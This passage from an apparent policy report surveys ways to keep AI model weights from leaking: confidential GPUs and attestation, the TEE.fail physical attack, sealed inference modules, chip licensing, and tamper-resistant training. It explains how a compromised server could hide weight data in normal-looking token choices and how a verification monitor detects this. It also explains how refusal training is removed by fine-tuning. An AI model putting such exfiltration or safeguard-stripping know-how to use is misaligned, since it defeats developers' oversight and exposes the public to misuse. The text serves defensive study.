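CryptoTensors gives the best protection against outsiders because it uses a standard cipher that cryptographers have studied for decades. Neither a casual user nor a skilled fine-tuner can use the model if they have only the encrypted file. ADALOC should stop a casual user, but a skilled fine-tuner might rebuild the missing weights and upload the result for everyone.

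A commercial host is harder to stop because it needs the key to run the model. OML 1.0 is the only one of these designs aimed mainly at such a host, and it relies on the host having a deposit to lose. A state could order the host to hand over the key or the decrypted weights.

Nobody has shown that these designs work at the scale of the best open-weight models. The largest model in any of the experiments had 32 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has almost 90 times as many. CryptoTensors would probably scale most easily, since it handles each tensor separately and adds no computation once the model is loaded.

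Yang and colleagues note that if a lock fails after release, switching to a better design protects only later copies. The first lock therefore has to last as long as the weights are worth stealing or dangerous to release.

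## Confidential GPUs: running protected weights on a customer's machine

With CryptoTensors, an authorised customer can copy the decrypted weights out of the computer's memory. Confidential computing tries to prevent this by decrypting the weights only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

TEEs first appeared in ordinary processors, but large models run on graphics processors (GPUs). NVIDIA introduced the first commercial GPU with a TEE, the H100, with cloud computing in mind. A bank, for example, might want to hide its records from the company that rents it a server. A model developer can use the same hardware to hide weights from a customer, but then the person the developer wants to keep out owns the machine.

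### One protected run

Suppose a hospital buys a server and wants to run a developer's closed model on patient records that must not leave the building. NVIDIA publishes only an outline of how its GPU protects such a run. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the rest for the H100 from patents, driver code and intercepted messages. A run goes roughly as follows:

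1. The GPU arrives with an identity. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into fuses on the chip. Nobody can change the key afterwards, and only a security processor inside the GPU can read it.
2. The GPU starts up through secure boot. Its control processors start one after another, and each runs only firmware (the chip's built-in software) that carries a valid NVIDIA signature. The hospital therefore can't substitute firmware of its own.
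3. The server starts a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the Intel or AMD processor encrypts. The hospital's operating system never gets the key to that memory. The virtual machine and the GPU then agree on secret session keys for the connection between them.
4. The hardware produces an attestation. The GPU computes a hash of each piece of its firmware and settings, which is a short code that changes if the original changes. It puts these hashes in a report and signs it with a key derived from the one in its fuses. The Intel or AMD processor signs a similar report about the software in the virtual machine.
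5. The developer checks both reports. It traces the signatures back to the chip makers, asks NVIDIA's online service whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the hashes with lists of approved values.
6. If everything matches, the developer releases the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine. The *AMD GPZ Technical Report* (2022) describes this order as common practice: the owner starts a loader that contains no secrets, verifies it remotely, and only then sends the secrets.
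7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with a session key and passes them to the GPU. The GPU decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory and runs the model on the patient records.
8. The GPU encrypts the output and returns it to the virtual machine, which decrypts it and sends the answer to the hospital's software. Before anyone else can use that part of the GPU's memory, the GPU wipes it and deletes the session keys.

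Gu and colleagues note that the weights are unencrypted in the GPU's memory during a run. The GPU blocks outside requests for that region, and the memory is hard to probe because it is in the same sealed package as the processor.

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that the software is safe. If the approved virtual machine let an administrator export files, the hospital could log in and export the weights, and every hash would still match. The developer must therefore control all the software in the virtual machine and lock the hospital out of it. On a rented cloud server, the customer usually controls the virtual machine.

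### What the developer has to trust

The developer relies on Intel or AMD for the virtual machine and on NVIDIA for the GPU. Either chip maker could undo the protection by signing malicious firmware or losing control of its signing keys. Outsiders can't inspect most of NVIDIA's part, because the firmware is closed.

Gu and colleagues tested what a hostile operator could learn from the traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. The commands were encrypted, but much of the information about them was readable. An attacker could also alter some of this information, which might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. How long a large transfer took revealed its approximate size. These leaks reveal far less than the weights themselves. However, the team could not assess the path used by CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, because that software is closed too. They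 reported their findings to NVIDIA.

Gu and colleagues also scanned the GPU's control registers, which hold settings that an operator can normally read and change. With protection on, 99.78% of the readings were zero, but 1,042 fields still returned values. The researchers want NVIDIA to explain what these fields are for.

The virtual machine is at least as important as the GPU, because it handles the weights before the GPU does. Researchers found that a malicious host could infer sensitive data from confidential virtual machines by observing how they used shared parts of the processor. In its response, *TDXRay* (2026), Intel said that carefully written software inside the virtual machine can prevent this, so security depends partly on the developer's own code.

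Some faults can't be patched. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that if cryptographers abandon a cipher built into a chip, the owner has to replace the hardware.

### What protection costs

Early measurements on the H100 differed widely. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found an overhead below 7% for most queries and almost none for larger models and longer texts. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, found that the same type of GPU handled 45–70% more work with protection off, which means that protection reduced throughput by 31–41%.

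The difference comes largely from the task. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues kept swapping models in and out of the GPU's memory, and each swap meant encrypting and decrypting a whole set of weights. A hospital that loads one model and leaves it there only has to do this once.

Protection can noticeably slow inference even when only one model is loaded. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports tests run for Anonym, part of Mozilla, on an H100 rented in Google's cloud. With protection on, a Mistral model with seven billion weights slowed from 1,459 tokens a second to 1,239, a drop of 15%, and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights slowed by 17%. (The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the slower speed.) The first token took 22% longer to arrive from Mistral and 28% longer from Qwen3. The paper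 suggests reserving 15–25% extra capacity at first and then testing with real traffic.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) helps explain the spread. It compares runs on a server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs that differed only in whether protection was on. Protection reduced throughput by about 1–3% for well-configured inference, but could reduce it by 30–40% with standard software.

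The GPU calculates just as fast with protection on, but communication takes longer. Submitting a task from the main processor to the GPU takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. Asad and Grunseid built a test program that submitted about 181 tasks per step of text generation, and protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. When they recorded the sequence in advance and submitted it as one unit, protection made the step only 4% longer. Protection slowed training on eight GPUs by 10–13%, because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data.

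Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which benefits from low figures, and most of Zhu's team worked for Phala Network, which is also in the field. But Asad and Grunseid report both good and bad configurations and trace the delay to a specific cause, so their result is believable for a well-tuned server. A hospital that installs standard software should expect something closer to Mozilla's figures, or worse. In either case, speed is no longer a strong reason to reject confidential GPUs.

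### From one GPU to eight

Early on, a confidential virtual machine could use only one H100, and this limit mattered more than the GPU's speed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so at one byte per weight it can hold at most 80 billion weights, and fewer in practice because running the model also takes memory. Gu and colleagues had a server with eight H100s but could assign only one to a confidential virtual machine.

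This limitation no longer holds for current hardware, though Ansari, citing earlier work, still called it the central one in April 2026. In Asad and Grunseid's server, all eight B200s ran one model together over encrypted links. Each B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, for a total of 1.46 terabytes.

That is still slightly too little for a closed model with files as large as Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes. It would need more than one of these servers or a larger system. Asad and Grunseid did not measure protected traffic between servers, and they expect it to be harder. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Rubin generation brings encryption to a whole rack of 72 GPUs.

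### Gemini on a customer's premises

Google already installs a closed model on hardware that its customers own. Hecht's 2025 announcement, *NVIDIA Brings Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises With Google Cloud*, promised that customers could keep their prompts and data private and that the model's owner could prevent unauthorised access to the model. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* also lists model weights among the things the system protects while in use. SC Media reported that early customers included several Singapore government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI.

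The customer must buy one configuration, a Dell server with two Intel processors and eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, and give Google the server's identification numbers. A Google technician then installs the software on site. The only model listed is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which runs inside confidential virtual machines. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* explains that the customer's programs send requests to an address on the local network, so the data stays on the premises. The customer receives the model's answers without getting a usable copy of its weights.

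Although the model runs locally, the server also needs a constant internet connection to keep proving to Google that the virtual machines are intact. According to Google Cloud, if this "heartbeat" stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it resumes. A hospital with a two-hour internet failure would lose the model for about an hour and a half. In exchange, Google can switch off a copy in someone else's building, which no developer of an open-weight model can do.

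Google also sells an air-gapped version, which has no outside connection. Cirrascale, which offers Gemini on its own platform, advertises both versions. An air-gapped server can't send Google a heartbeat, so Google loses that way of switching it off. Google would probably also find it hardest to recover a server from the customers who most want isolation, such as defence ministries.

This deployment combines a licence with protected hardware. Google knows who each customer is, has a contract with them and has sent someone to the site. These measures matter because attestation can show that a chip is genuine but not who has physical access to it.

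In *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI* (April 2026), Buck announced a preview of on-premises Gemini on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs, which include the B200. Buck wrote that prompts and fine-tuning data would be hidden even from "the infrastructure operators".

### When the attacker owns the machine

Research published in October 2025 casts doubt on that promise. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the TEEs in current Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the attack, called TEE.fail, needs equipment that costs less than $1,000. Two slightly earlier attacks had worked only on servers with an older type of memory.

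TEE.fail also affects NVIDIA's system, although it does not break into the GPU. The GPU relies on the confidential virtual machine, and the attacker can obtain the keys that the main processor uses to sign attestations. The researchers could then run AI programs without protection while the attestation still appeared valid. A model developer who checks the attestation before releasing the decryption key could therefore send the key to a machine where the owner can read everything.

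The chip makers do not dispute the finding but say they never promised to stop such attacks. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix because physical attacks were outside the scope of its protection. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025) and listed its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's threat model includes an attacker who intercepts traffic to the GPU or removes the card, but not one who opens the chip package to probe the memory inside.

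AMD has made at least one exception, releasing fixes for an attack that requires physical access even though it called the attack out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the attack, and some of the fixes came out in December 2025. AMD again declined to release a fix for a different physical attack, described in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. A developer therefore can't count on a fix, and a fix would not recover weights already extracted.

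Excluding physical attacks makes some sense in a cloud data centre. The cloud company has guards, cameras and a reputation to protect, and few of its employees can touch a particular server unobserved. The protection then mainly has to stop hackers and administrators who work remotely. But Schneier (2025) argued in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is exactly the threat these systems are supposed to address. The news article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) likewise criticised exaggerated promises by companies that sell or use secure enclaves.

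Schneier's objection is much stronger when the customer owns the machine. The hospital in the example controls the guards and cameras. A dishonest owner can work on the server for months and buy a spare for practice. The attack equipment costs very little compared with a server that holds eight high-end GPUs. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, which the owner has.

Google's certified server has fifth-generation Xeon processors and the type of memory that TEE.fail targets. Google therefore can't rely on Intel's guarantee against a customer who is willing to tamper with the server, and has to rely partly on the contract. TEE.fail may still not be enough to extract Gemini from the server, because Google may have added defences that it does not describe.

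The number of customers matters here for the same reason as in the Llama leak. If 300 customers each have a 0.1% chance of extracting the weights and publishing them, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%. Protected hardware should make each customer's chance of leaking the weights much smaller than it was for Llama, because extracting them from the hardware takes skill, unlike copying a file.

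A confidential GPU is a serious obstacle to a casual user or a remote intruder. A commercial host has the engineers to attack it, but would risk its contract and its business. A state that owns the server has the skill and time to attack it, and little reason to fear a lawsuit. Purpose-built sealed devices, such as the module Gekker and colleagues propose, are meant to defend against such a state.

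### Hiding weights with mathematics

Cryptography can hide weights without relying on a sealed chip. With homomorphic encryption, the customer's machine never has the key, so taking the machine apart reveals nothing useful.

Multiparty computation instead splits the secret among several computers. The spam filter's weight of 2 on "prize" could become two shares, 7 and −5, held by different computers. If an email contains "prize" twice, one computer calculates 7 × 2 = 14 and the other −5 × 2 = −10. The results add up to 4, which is the weight times the word count, although neither computer holds the weight itself. Real systems choose the shares at random in a way that ensures one share alone reveals nothing.

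Addition is easy to split up like this. Checking whether the final score is above zero is harder, because the computers have to exchange messages to do it without revealing their shares. Every layer of a language model has steps that require such exchanges. The customer also depends on whoever holds the other share, so a hospital couldn't run the model alone. If the holders pool their shares, the secret is exposed.

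Yang and colleagues describe both methods as provably secure under standard assumptions, but with overhead orders of magnitude above normal inference, which they consider too high for large language models or real-time answers. A service that normally needs 100 GPUs would need about 103 in a well-configured confidential version, compared with 100,000 under a thousandfold slowdown, which is near the low end for homomorphic encryption.

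A zero-knowledge proof instead lets someone prove that they carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. The owner of the spam filter could publish a code that commits them to one set of weights, then prove for each email that the score came from those weights, without disclosing the weights themselves. This would help a customer who suspects that a commercial host has substituted a cheaper model.

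A zero-knowledge proof can't keep the weights from the host, because the host needs them to produce the proof. An attestation takes far less computation and can give similar evidence about which model is running, as long as the hardware is secure. Ansari cites earlier work that found zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient at the scale needed to check how a developer trained a model.

| Method | How it hides the weights from the machine's owner | What the developer relies on | Cost |
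|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential GPU | Keeps usable weights behind a hardware barrier | Chip makers, and an owner who does not tamper | About 1–20% for one loaded model, more with poor settings |
| Homomorphic encryption | Never decrypts them on that machine | Standard cryptographic assumptions | Often 1,000 to 100,000 times the computing |
| Multiparty computation | Gives each computer only a share | Share holders who do not collude | Orders of magnitude above normal inference |
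| Zero-knowledge proof | Doesn't hide them from whoever runs the model | Does not apply | Too high for proofs about large-scale training |

None of these methods prevents distillation.

### Weights that are already public

Everything so far assumes that the customer has no other copy of the weights. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) lists TEEs among the safeguards that users can bypass by downloading a model and running it themselves. A cloud company could host Kimi K3 on confidential GPUs, which would benefit customers who want to keep their prompts private, but this would not control the model itself because anyone can download it.

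Gomes is more hopeful and proposes TEEs and attestation as part of a system that would let weights circulate freely while the hardware enforced the rules. The proposal depends on limiting how much computing a chip may do for programs that lack an attestation. Today's confidential GPUs have no such limit, so a customer can switch the protection off and run any model at full speed. Controlling public weights this way would require chips that block unapproved programs, and the many GPUs already in use would remain outside the system.

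A developer therefore has to choose confidential computing before release. It suits a company like Google, which wants to put a closed model in a customer's building. It could also let outsiders try a model locally before the developer decides whether to publish the weights.

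## Sealed inference modules and chips that need a licence

A confidential GPU is a general-purpose chip with added protection, and someone who owns the server can attack everything around it. Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module, a sealed device that would only run inference. The developer would load the weights into it, customers would send it prompts, and only answers would come out. The experts they consulted ranked the module eighth in importance among AI security projects, but did not put it among the ten most cost-effective.

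A sealed module can protect only weights that have not leaked. Other proposals focus on chips, which leaked models also need to run. These chips would stop or slow down unless their owner kept renewing a licence.

### Inside the sealed module

A trusted execution environment depends on dozens of hardware and software components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights. The sealed module would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions. Its accelerator, the chip that does the arithmetic, would perform only the operations a language model needs to produce an answer. Gekker and colleagues hope the simple design will let engineers prove mathematically that the module's main protections work, which is impractical for an ordinary GPU.

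The memory would have a write-once store for the weights and a separate area for prompts, intermediate results and answers. Fixed circuits would carry the weights to where the accelerator needs them, and no instruction could copy the weights into the other area. A separate monitor would check that the accelerator performed only valid operations. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets.

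A sealed module can still reveal a model's weights through its answers. Suppose the spam filter ran in such a module and returned its score for each email. If an empty email scores −1 and an email containing only "prize" scores 1, the user can subtract to find that the weight on "prize" is 2, without opening the module. Each answer would reveal much less if the module returned only "junk" or "not junk". The module therefore also needs an interface that limits what its answers reveal.

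Most of the parts do not exist yet:

| Part | Closest existing technology | What is missing | Time estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-only accelerator | General-purpose GPUs | A fast chip with no instruction that could export weights | None given |
| Sealed enclosure | Devices built to FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic hardware | Specifications and defences aimed at states | 18 months to 4 years |
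| Limited interface | Sealed devices that hold cryptographic keys | A proven limit on what a model's answers reveal | None given |
| Attestation and key management | Systems run by chip makers | Checks that survive firmware updates, and a decision on who holds the keys | None given |
| Complete module | None | All of the above in one device | Probably several years |

The estimate for the enclosure comes from leading chip firms. The enclosure is the part most like existing products, since companies already sell sealed devices for cryptographic keys. Those devices contain fairly simple circuits, whereas the module would have to enclose the equivalent of a whole GPU. Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10%.

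Model size is another difficulty. A closed model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, would take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte per weight. Ten H200 GPUs have just enough memory to hold that, with almost no room for prompts or intermediate results. The enclosure would have to contain many chips, or several modules would have to exchange data over protected links.

### How long it would take to copy the weights

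A limit on how fast data can leave the module would slow down a thief. In the worst case, an attacker has defeated the module's other defences and controls everything it sends. Copying the weights then takes:

time = size of the weights ÷ output rate

At 1 megabyte per second, transferring 1.4 terabytes takes about 16 days. At 10 kilobytes per second, it takes about 4.4 years, by which time open-weight models would probably have overtaken the stolen one.

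The slower rate still allows a useful service. If a token takes up about four bytes of text, 10 kilobytes per second is 2,500 tokens a second, enough to serve 50 people at 50 tokens a second each. A company with 5,000 simultaneous users would need 100 such modules. But an attacker who controlled all 100 could copy a different hundredth of the weights from each and again finish in 16 days. The limit therefore has to apply to the combined output of all the modules an attacker could reach.

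Compression shortens the copying time in proportion. If the thief accepts a slightly worse model and stores each weight in a quarter of a byte, the time falls from 4.4 years to 2.2. If a tenth of the original data is enough, copying takes about five months.

An output limit does little to prevent distillation, in which the thief trains a new model on the module's answers and never needs the weights. If this takes 10 million answers of 500 tokens each, they total 20 gigabytes, which a module limited to 10 kilobytes per second would deliver in 23 days. The distilled model would probably be weaker than the original, and the thief would have to pay for its training.

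Gekker and colleagues suggest returning only the most likely tokens instead of full probabilities, withholding the model's reasoning, adding a little noise, and watching for suspicious patterns of questions. Each measure has a drawback for honest users. Noise makes answers worse, for example, and a hospital may not want anyone to monitor its questions. They say developers need to solve distillation before the module can fully achieve its purpose.

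### Checking answers for hidden weights

An attacker who sends raw weights through the output is easy to notice because the answers turn into gibberish, so a cleverer attacker hides the weights in normal-looking text. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed a way to detect this hidden data on a compromised server.

The method relies on how a language model picks words. Suppose that after "The cat" a model gives "sat" a probability of 60%, "slept" 30% and "ran" 10%. The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.6 selects "sat", one between 0.6 and 0.9 selects "slept", and anything higher selects "ran". The software generates these numbers from a seed, a starting value that lets someone else reproduce them exactly.

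If the draw is 0.45, an honest server sends "sat". A compromised server could send "slept" instead to signal one bit of a weight. A reader would see nothing odd, but someone who knew the seed could repeat the draw and find that "slept" was the wrong word.

The check can't be perfect, because GPUs round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. If the draw is 0.5999, a tiny change in the probabilities could make either "sat" or "slept" correct, so an attacker can hide one bit there. In the tests, only about 2% of tokens were ambiguous in this way. (The tests used a different method of drawing words, but the principle is the same.)

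The full system works as follows:

1. The server that passes messages between users and the model logs each prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server picks answers at random and runs them through a trusted copy of the model. It can check all the words of an answer in one pass, which takes less computing than writing the answer did.
3. The verification server scores how plausible each token is, given the seed.
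4. The security team investigates if too many tokens are implausible.

If 1% of messages contain hidden data, a sample of only about 460 messages has a 99% chance of including at least one that does.

Rinberg and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 30 billion weights on 500 prompts from real conversations. With the largest model, an attacker who wanted to avoid detection could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity for hidden data, which makes theft at least 200 times slower. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a server that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate of 1%, but its main text gives 0.01%. Per million tokens checked, these rates would produce 10,000 and 100 false alarms respectively.

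If the same slowdown held for a model of 2.8 trillion weights, a module sending 1 megabyte per second would take almost nine years to leak them instead of 16 days. A module without verification would leak them in half that time even if it sent only 10 kilobytes per second. Verification could therefore let a developer serve many more customers without making theft easier, though nobody has tested it on a model of that size.

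The result depends on strong assumptions. The verification server and logs must be intact, and the attacker must not be able to choose the seeds or predict which answers the server will check. Rinberg and colleagues also exclude physical attacks and side channels, such as signals hidden in the timing of messages. These conditions are plausible in a developer's own data centre, but in a hospital the trusted copy would need its own sealed module, and the logs would contain patient records.

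The method detects hidden transfer but does not stop it unless the operator holds back answers until they pass the check. It has no effect on distillation, since a distiller collects honest answers.

### Licences for chips

Anyone who obtains leaked weights still needs chips to run them, and a model as large as Kimi K3 needs at least a dozen data-centre GPUs. Researchers at RAND and the Center for a New American Security therefore proposed offline licensing, in which a chip works properly only while it has an up-to-date digital permission. The restriction applies to the chip, whether its user stole the weights, got them from a torrent or downloaded them lawfully.

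Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a simple form of chip licensing that chip makers might add to existing GPUs with a firmware update. The licence is a small file signed by a regulator. It names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, or about six days at two billion cycles a second. The firmware checks that the signature is valid, that the licence names this chip and that the serial number is higher than the last one used. It then counts down the cycles and halts the chip when none remain.

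As Ansari describes it, RAND's version would slow the chip to 1% of its normal performance when the licence ran out. An answer that normally takes 10 seconds would take almost 17 minutes. That would ruin a commercial service, but someone who wanted a single dangerous answer could still get it by waiting.

Enforcing licences in firmware is quick to deploy but leaves an attacker few barriers to break. An owner who can rewrite the chip's record of used licences can reuse a licence. If the chip maker releases faulty firmware, owners can exploit the fault indefinitely by never installing the fix.

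### Renewing a permission step by step

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes to build the lock into the circuits instead. Each chip would contain thousands of small "security blocks", and each block would control a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or directing data to the left or right. A renewal works like this:

1. When the chip starts up, every block has a usage allowance of zero, so the operations it controls do not work.
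2. Each block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, that it will almost certainly never generate again.
3. The chip collects the nonces, and its owner sends them to the authoriser, which might be a national regulator or an international body.
4. If the authoriser approves, it signs each nonce with a secret key and returns the signatures as licences.
5. Each block checks its licence against a public key built into the circuit. If the signature is valid and matches the block's own nonce, the block increases its allowance.
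6. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip until the next renewal.

The random nonce prevents an owner from reusing an old licence, because the next renewal needs a signature on a different number. The chip holds only the public key, so taking it apart doesn't reveal how to make licences. To switch a chip off, the authoriser only has to stop issuing licences for it. This works even if someone has hidden the chip in a shielded room without an internet connection, where a shutdown signal would not reach it.

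Each block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

The large number of blocks is the main defence. One dishonest recipient was enough to leak the first Llama's weights, but here an attacker has to succeed many times. Suppose an attacker has a 99.9% chance of disabling any one block without damaging the chip, and needs to disable them all. With 1,000 blocks, the chance of success is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. With 10,000 blocks, it is about 1 in 22,000.

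These figures depend on each attempt being independent, but a mistake in the design, a stolen signing key or a back door added at the factory could defeat every block at once. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block, including some that don't rely on cryptography, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

Petrie mainly aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, which makes sense for stopping someone from training a powerful new model. But running a leaked model the size of Kimi K3 could take only a dozen chips. At a 37% success rate, an attacker would need about 33 chips to get 12 working ones. A design that makes large-scale training impractical might therefore still let a well-funded group run a stolen model.

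### The guarantee processor

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would put the controls in the same sealed enclosure as the AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an enclosure that contains one or more AI chips and a separate chip called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from an AI chip pass through this processor, which can encrypt them, record what the AI chip has done and, optionally, enforce rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both retrofitting existing hardware and designing new chips.

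The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early statement of the idea, sets two requirements. Nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by expert physical tampering, without permanently disabling the device. The people in charge should also be able to change the rules without replacing the hardware. For example, a regulator could begin with simple time-limited licences and later add limits on particular kinds of computation.

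Ansari points out that one enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but it also creates a single point of failure. Nobody has established how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip by handling all its traffic. The processor's designers expect early versions to compromise on security, and think a high standard of physical protection could take several years to achieve.

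### A licensed chip can run any model

A chip licence specifies a chip and an amount of computing, but not a model. If a hosting company with a valid licence loads leaked weights, its GPUs perform the same kinds of multiplications as before, and the blocks deduct them from the licensed amount as usual. The regulator could refuse the next renewal, but only if it learned about the leaked model in some other way.

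Chip licences therefore work best against people who should not have the chips, such as thieves and smugglers. The regulator still needs to know who has each chip, because a smuggler could apply for a licence under a false name. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could report their location. A trusted server could time a chip's reply to a message. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away.

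Petrie leaves licences for particular model weights to future work. A guarantee processor might compute a hash of the weights and compare it with a list. A list of banned models would be almost useless, because changing the weight on "prize" from 2 to 2.001 hardly affects the spam filter but gives the file a completely different hash.

A list of approved models would be harder to evade than a list of banned ones, because a leaked model would not be on it even after small changes. However, every fine-tuned model would also need approval. A hospital that adapted an open-weight model to its own records would have to register the result before its chips would run it. This requirement would remove much of what makes open weights useful. The processor would also have to recognise a banned model if someone supplied its weights as ordinary input data to an approved program.

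### Chips already in use

Licence controls built into new chips can't restrict older chips. Ansari, drawing on earlier work, estimates that these controls would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. If work began now, most AI computing might come under the controls between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

The share of computing power without locks could shrink fairly quickly after that. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip had a lock, the older chips would provide only about 4% of the total after four years. But an attacker needs only a dozen working GPUs to run one leaked model, and small models would run on laptops that had no lock.

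A firmware update could reach some older chips sooner. In 2024 Petrie thought it possible within a year and noted that the H100 appeared to have the necessary security features. Governments could require the update, or chip makers could make it a condition of the warranty or of future purchases. These incentives work on companies that want to keep buying from the manufacturer, but someone with a smuggled GPU has no warranty to lose and can decline the update.

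Chip licences might therefore delay the use of leaked models without preventing it. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) similarly concludes that export controls and related tools can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently.

### Objections to remote disablement

A licensing system that can stop smuggled chips can also stop a hospital's chips if, for example, its internet connection fails or the authoriser makes an error. Petrie proposes making each licence last for days and preparing other ways to deliver the next one, such as satellite links or a storage device carried by hand. Google's on-premises Gemini servers, by comparison, shut down after 30 minutes without contact. A longer licence protects honest users better but gives a thief days of use before the chips stop.

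If the authoriser permanently lost its signing keys, every chip that depended on them would eventually stop for good. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places. But each backup is another target for theft, and someone with the keys could issue unlimited licences. Requiring several organisations to sign each licence reduces that risk.

For Ansari, the main objection is political. A government that controls the licences could threaten to shut down another country's AI industry, and many states would refuse to buy chips on those terms. The usual reply is to share control among several governments, but the result depends on the voting rule. If n governments hold keys and a licence needs k signatures, the number that must refuse in order to stop the chips is:

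n − k + 1

If five governments must all sign a licence, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing. If three signatures are enough, three governments must refuse to stop the chips. If one is enough, all five must refuse, and any one of them could keep smuggled chips running. Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

Buyers may also fear that the lock hides a way to spy on them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the question of trust in American technology when it discusses the Chip Security Act, Senator Tom Cotton's bill to require security features, such as location checks, on advanced chips before export. Petrie proposes that auditors inspect the design, then take apart a sample of finished chips to confirm that they match it. FlexHEG's designers recommend open-source components for the guarantee processor so that outsiders can examine how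 it works.

Incentives might persuade some buyers and manufacturers to adopt chips that need a licence. In December 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) proposed exempting chips with approved security features from new export restrictions. Customers who otherwise couldn't get advanced chips might accept a lock, but those who can already buy them freely have much less reason to.

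## Weights built to resist modification: Deep Ignorance and DLR-Lock

Developers of tamper-resistant weights assume that everyone will have the unencrypted weights, and try to limit what people can modify the model to do. Sealed hardware and technical keys, by contrast, are meant to keep usable weights away from the person running the model. Tamper resistance would still protect weights shared by torrent, because it would be built into every copy.

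*Deep Ignorance* and DLR-Lock are the two designs with the most detailed results. *Deep Ignorance* keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start, while DLR-Lock rebuilds a finished model so that it still runs at a usable speed but takes far more resources to retrain.

### Why trained refusals come off easily

A developer usually teaches a model to refuse late in training, by showing it harmful requests followed by refusals. Anyone with the weights can undo this by training the model further on examples of compliance. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, attackers can defeat even the fine-tuning methods meant to resist this, with dozens of examples and in minutes.

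Refusal training is this easy to undo because it leaves most of the model's knowledge in place. Suppose the spam filter's owner wants to let through prize emails from a sponsor, and adds a weight of −3 on the sponsor's name. An email with the name once and "prize" twice now scores 4 − 3 − 1 = 0 and gets through. But the filter still has its weight of 2 on "prize", so deleting the −3 restores the old behaviour. If the owner had trained the filter on mail that never mentioned prizes, it would have no weight on "prize", and someone would have to collect prize emails to train one.

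Researchers often measure resistance in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights using a small batch of examples. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of steps or more, but Casper and colleagues found that the best defences of the same kinds last only several hundred when other researchers attack them.

### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of training data. They trained one on ordinary data, and for the others they first removed documents on subjects related to biological weapons.

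The full filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, and about 92% of the main training documents passed this stage without further review. A small language model, which the team trained on 198,184 labelled documents, then classifies the rest. This second stage used less than 1% as much computing as training the main model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the second stage and discarded everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of the main training documents and included a good deal of harmless science.

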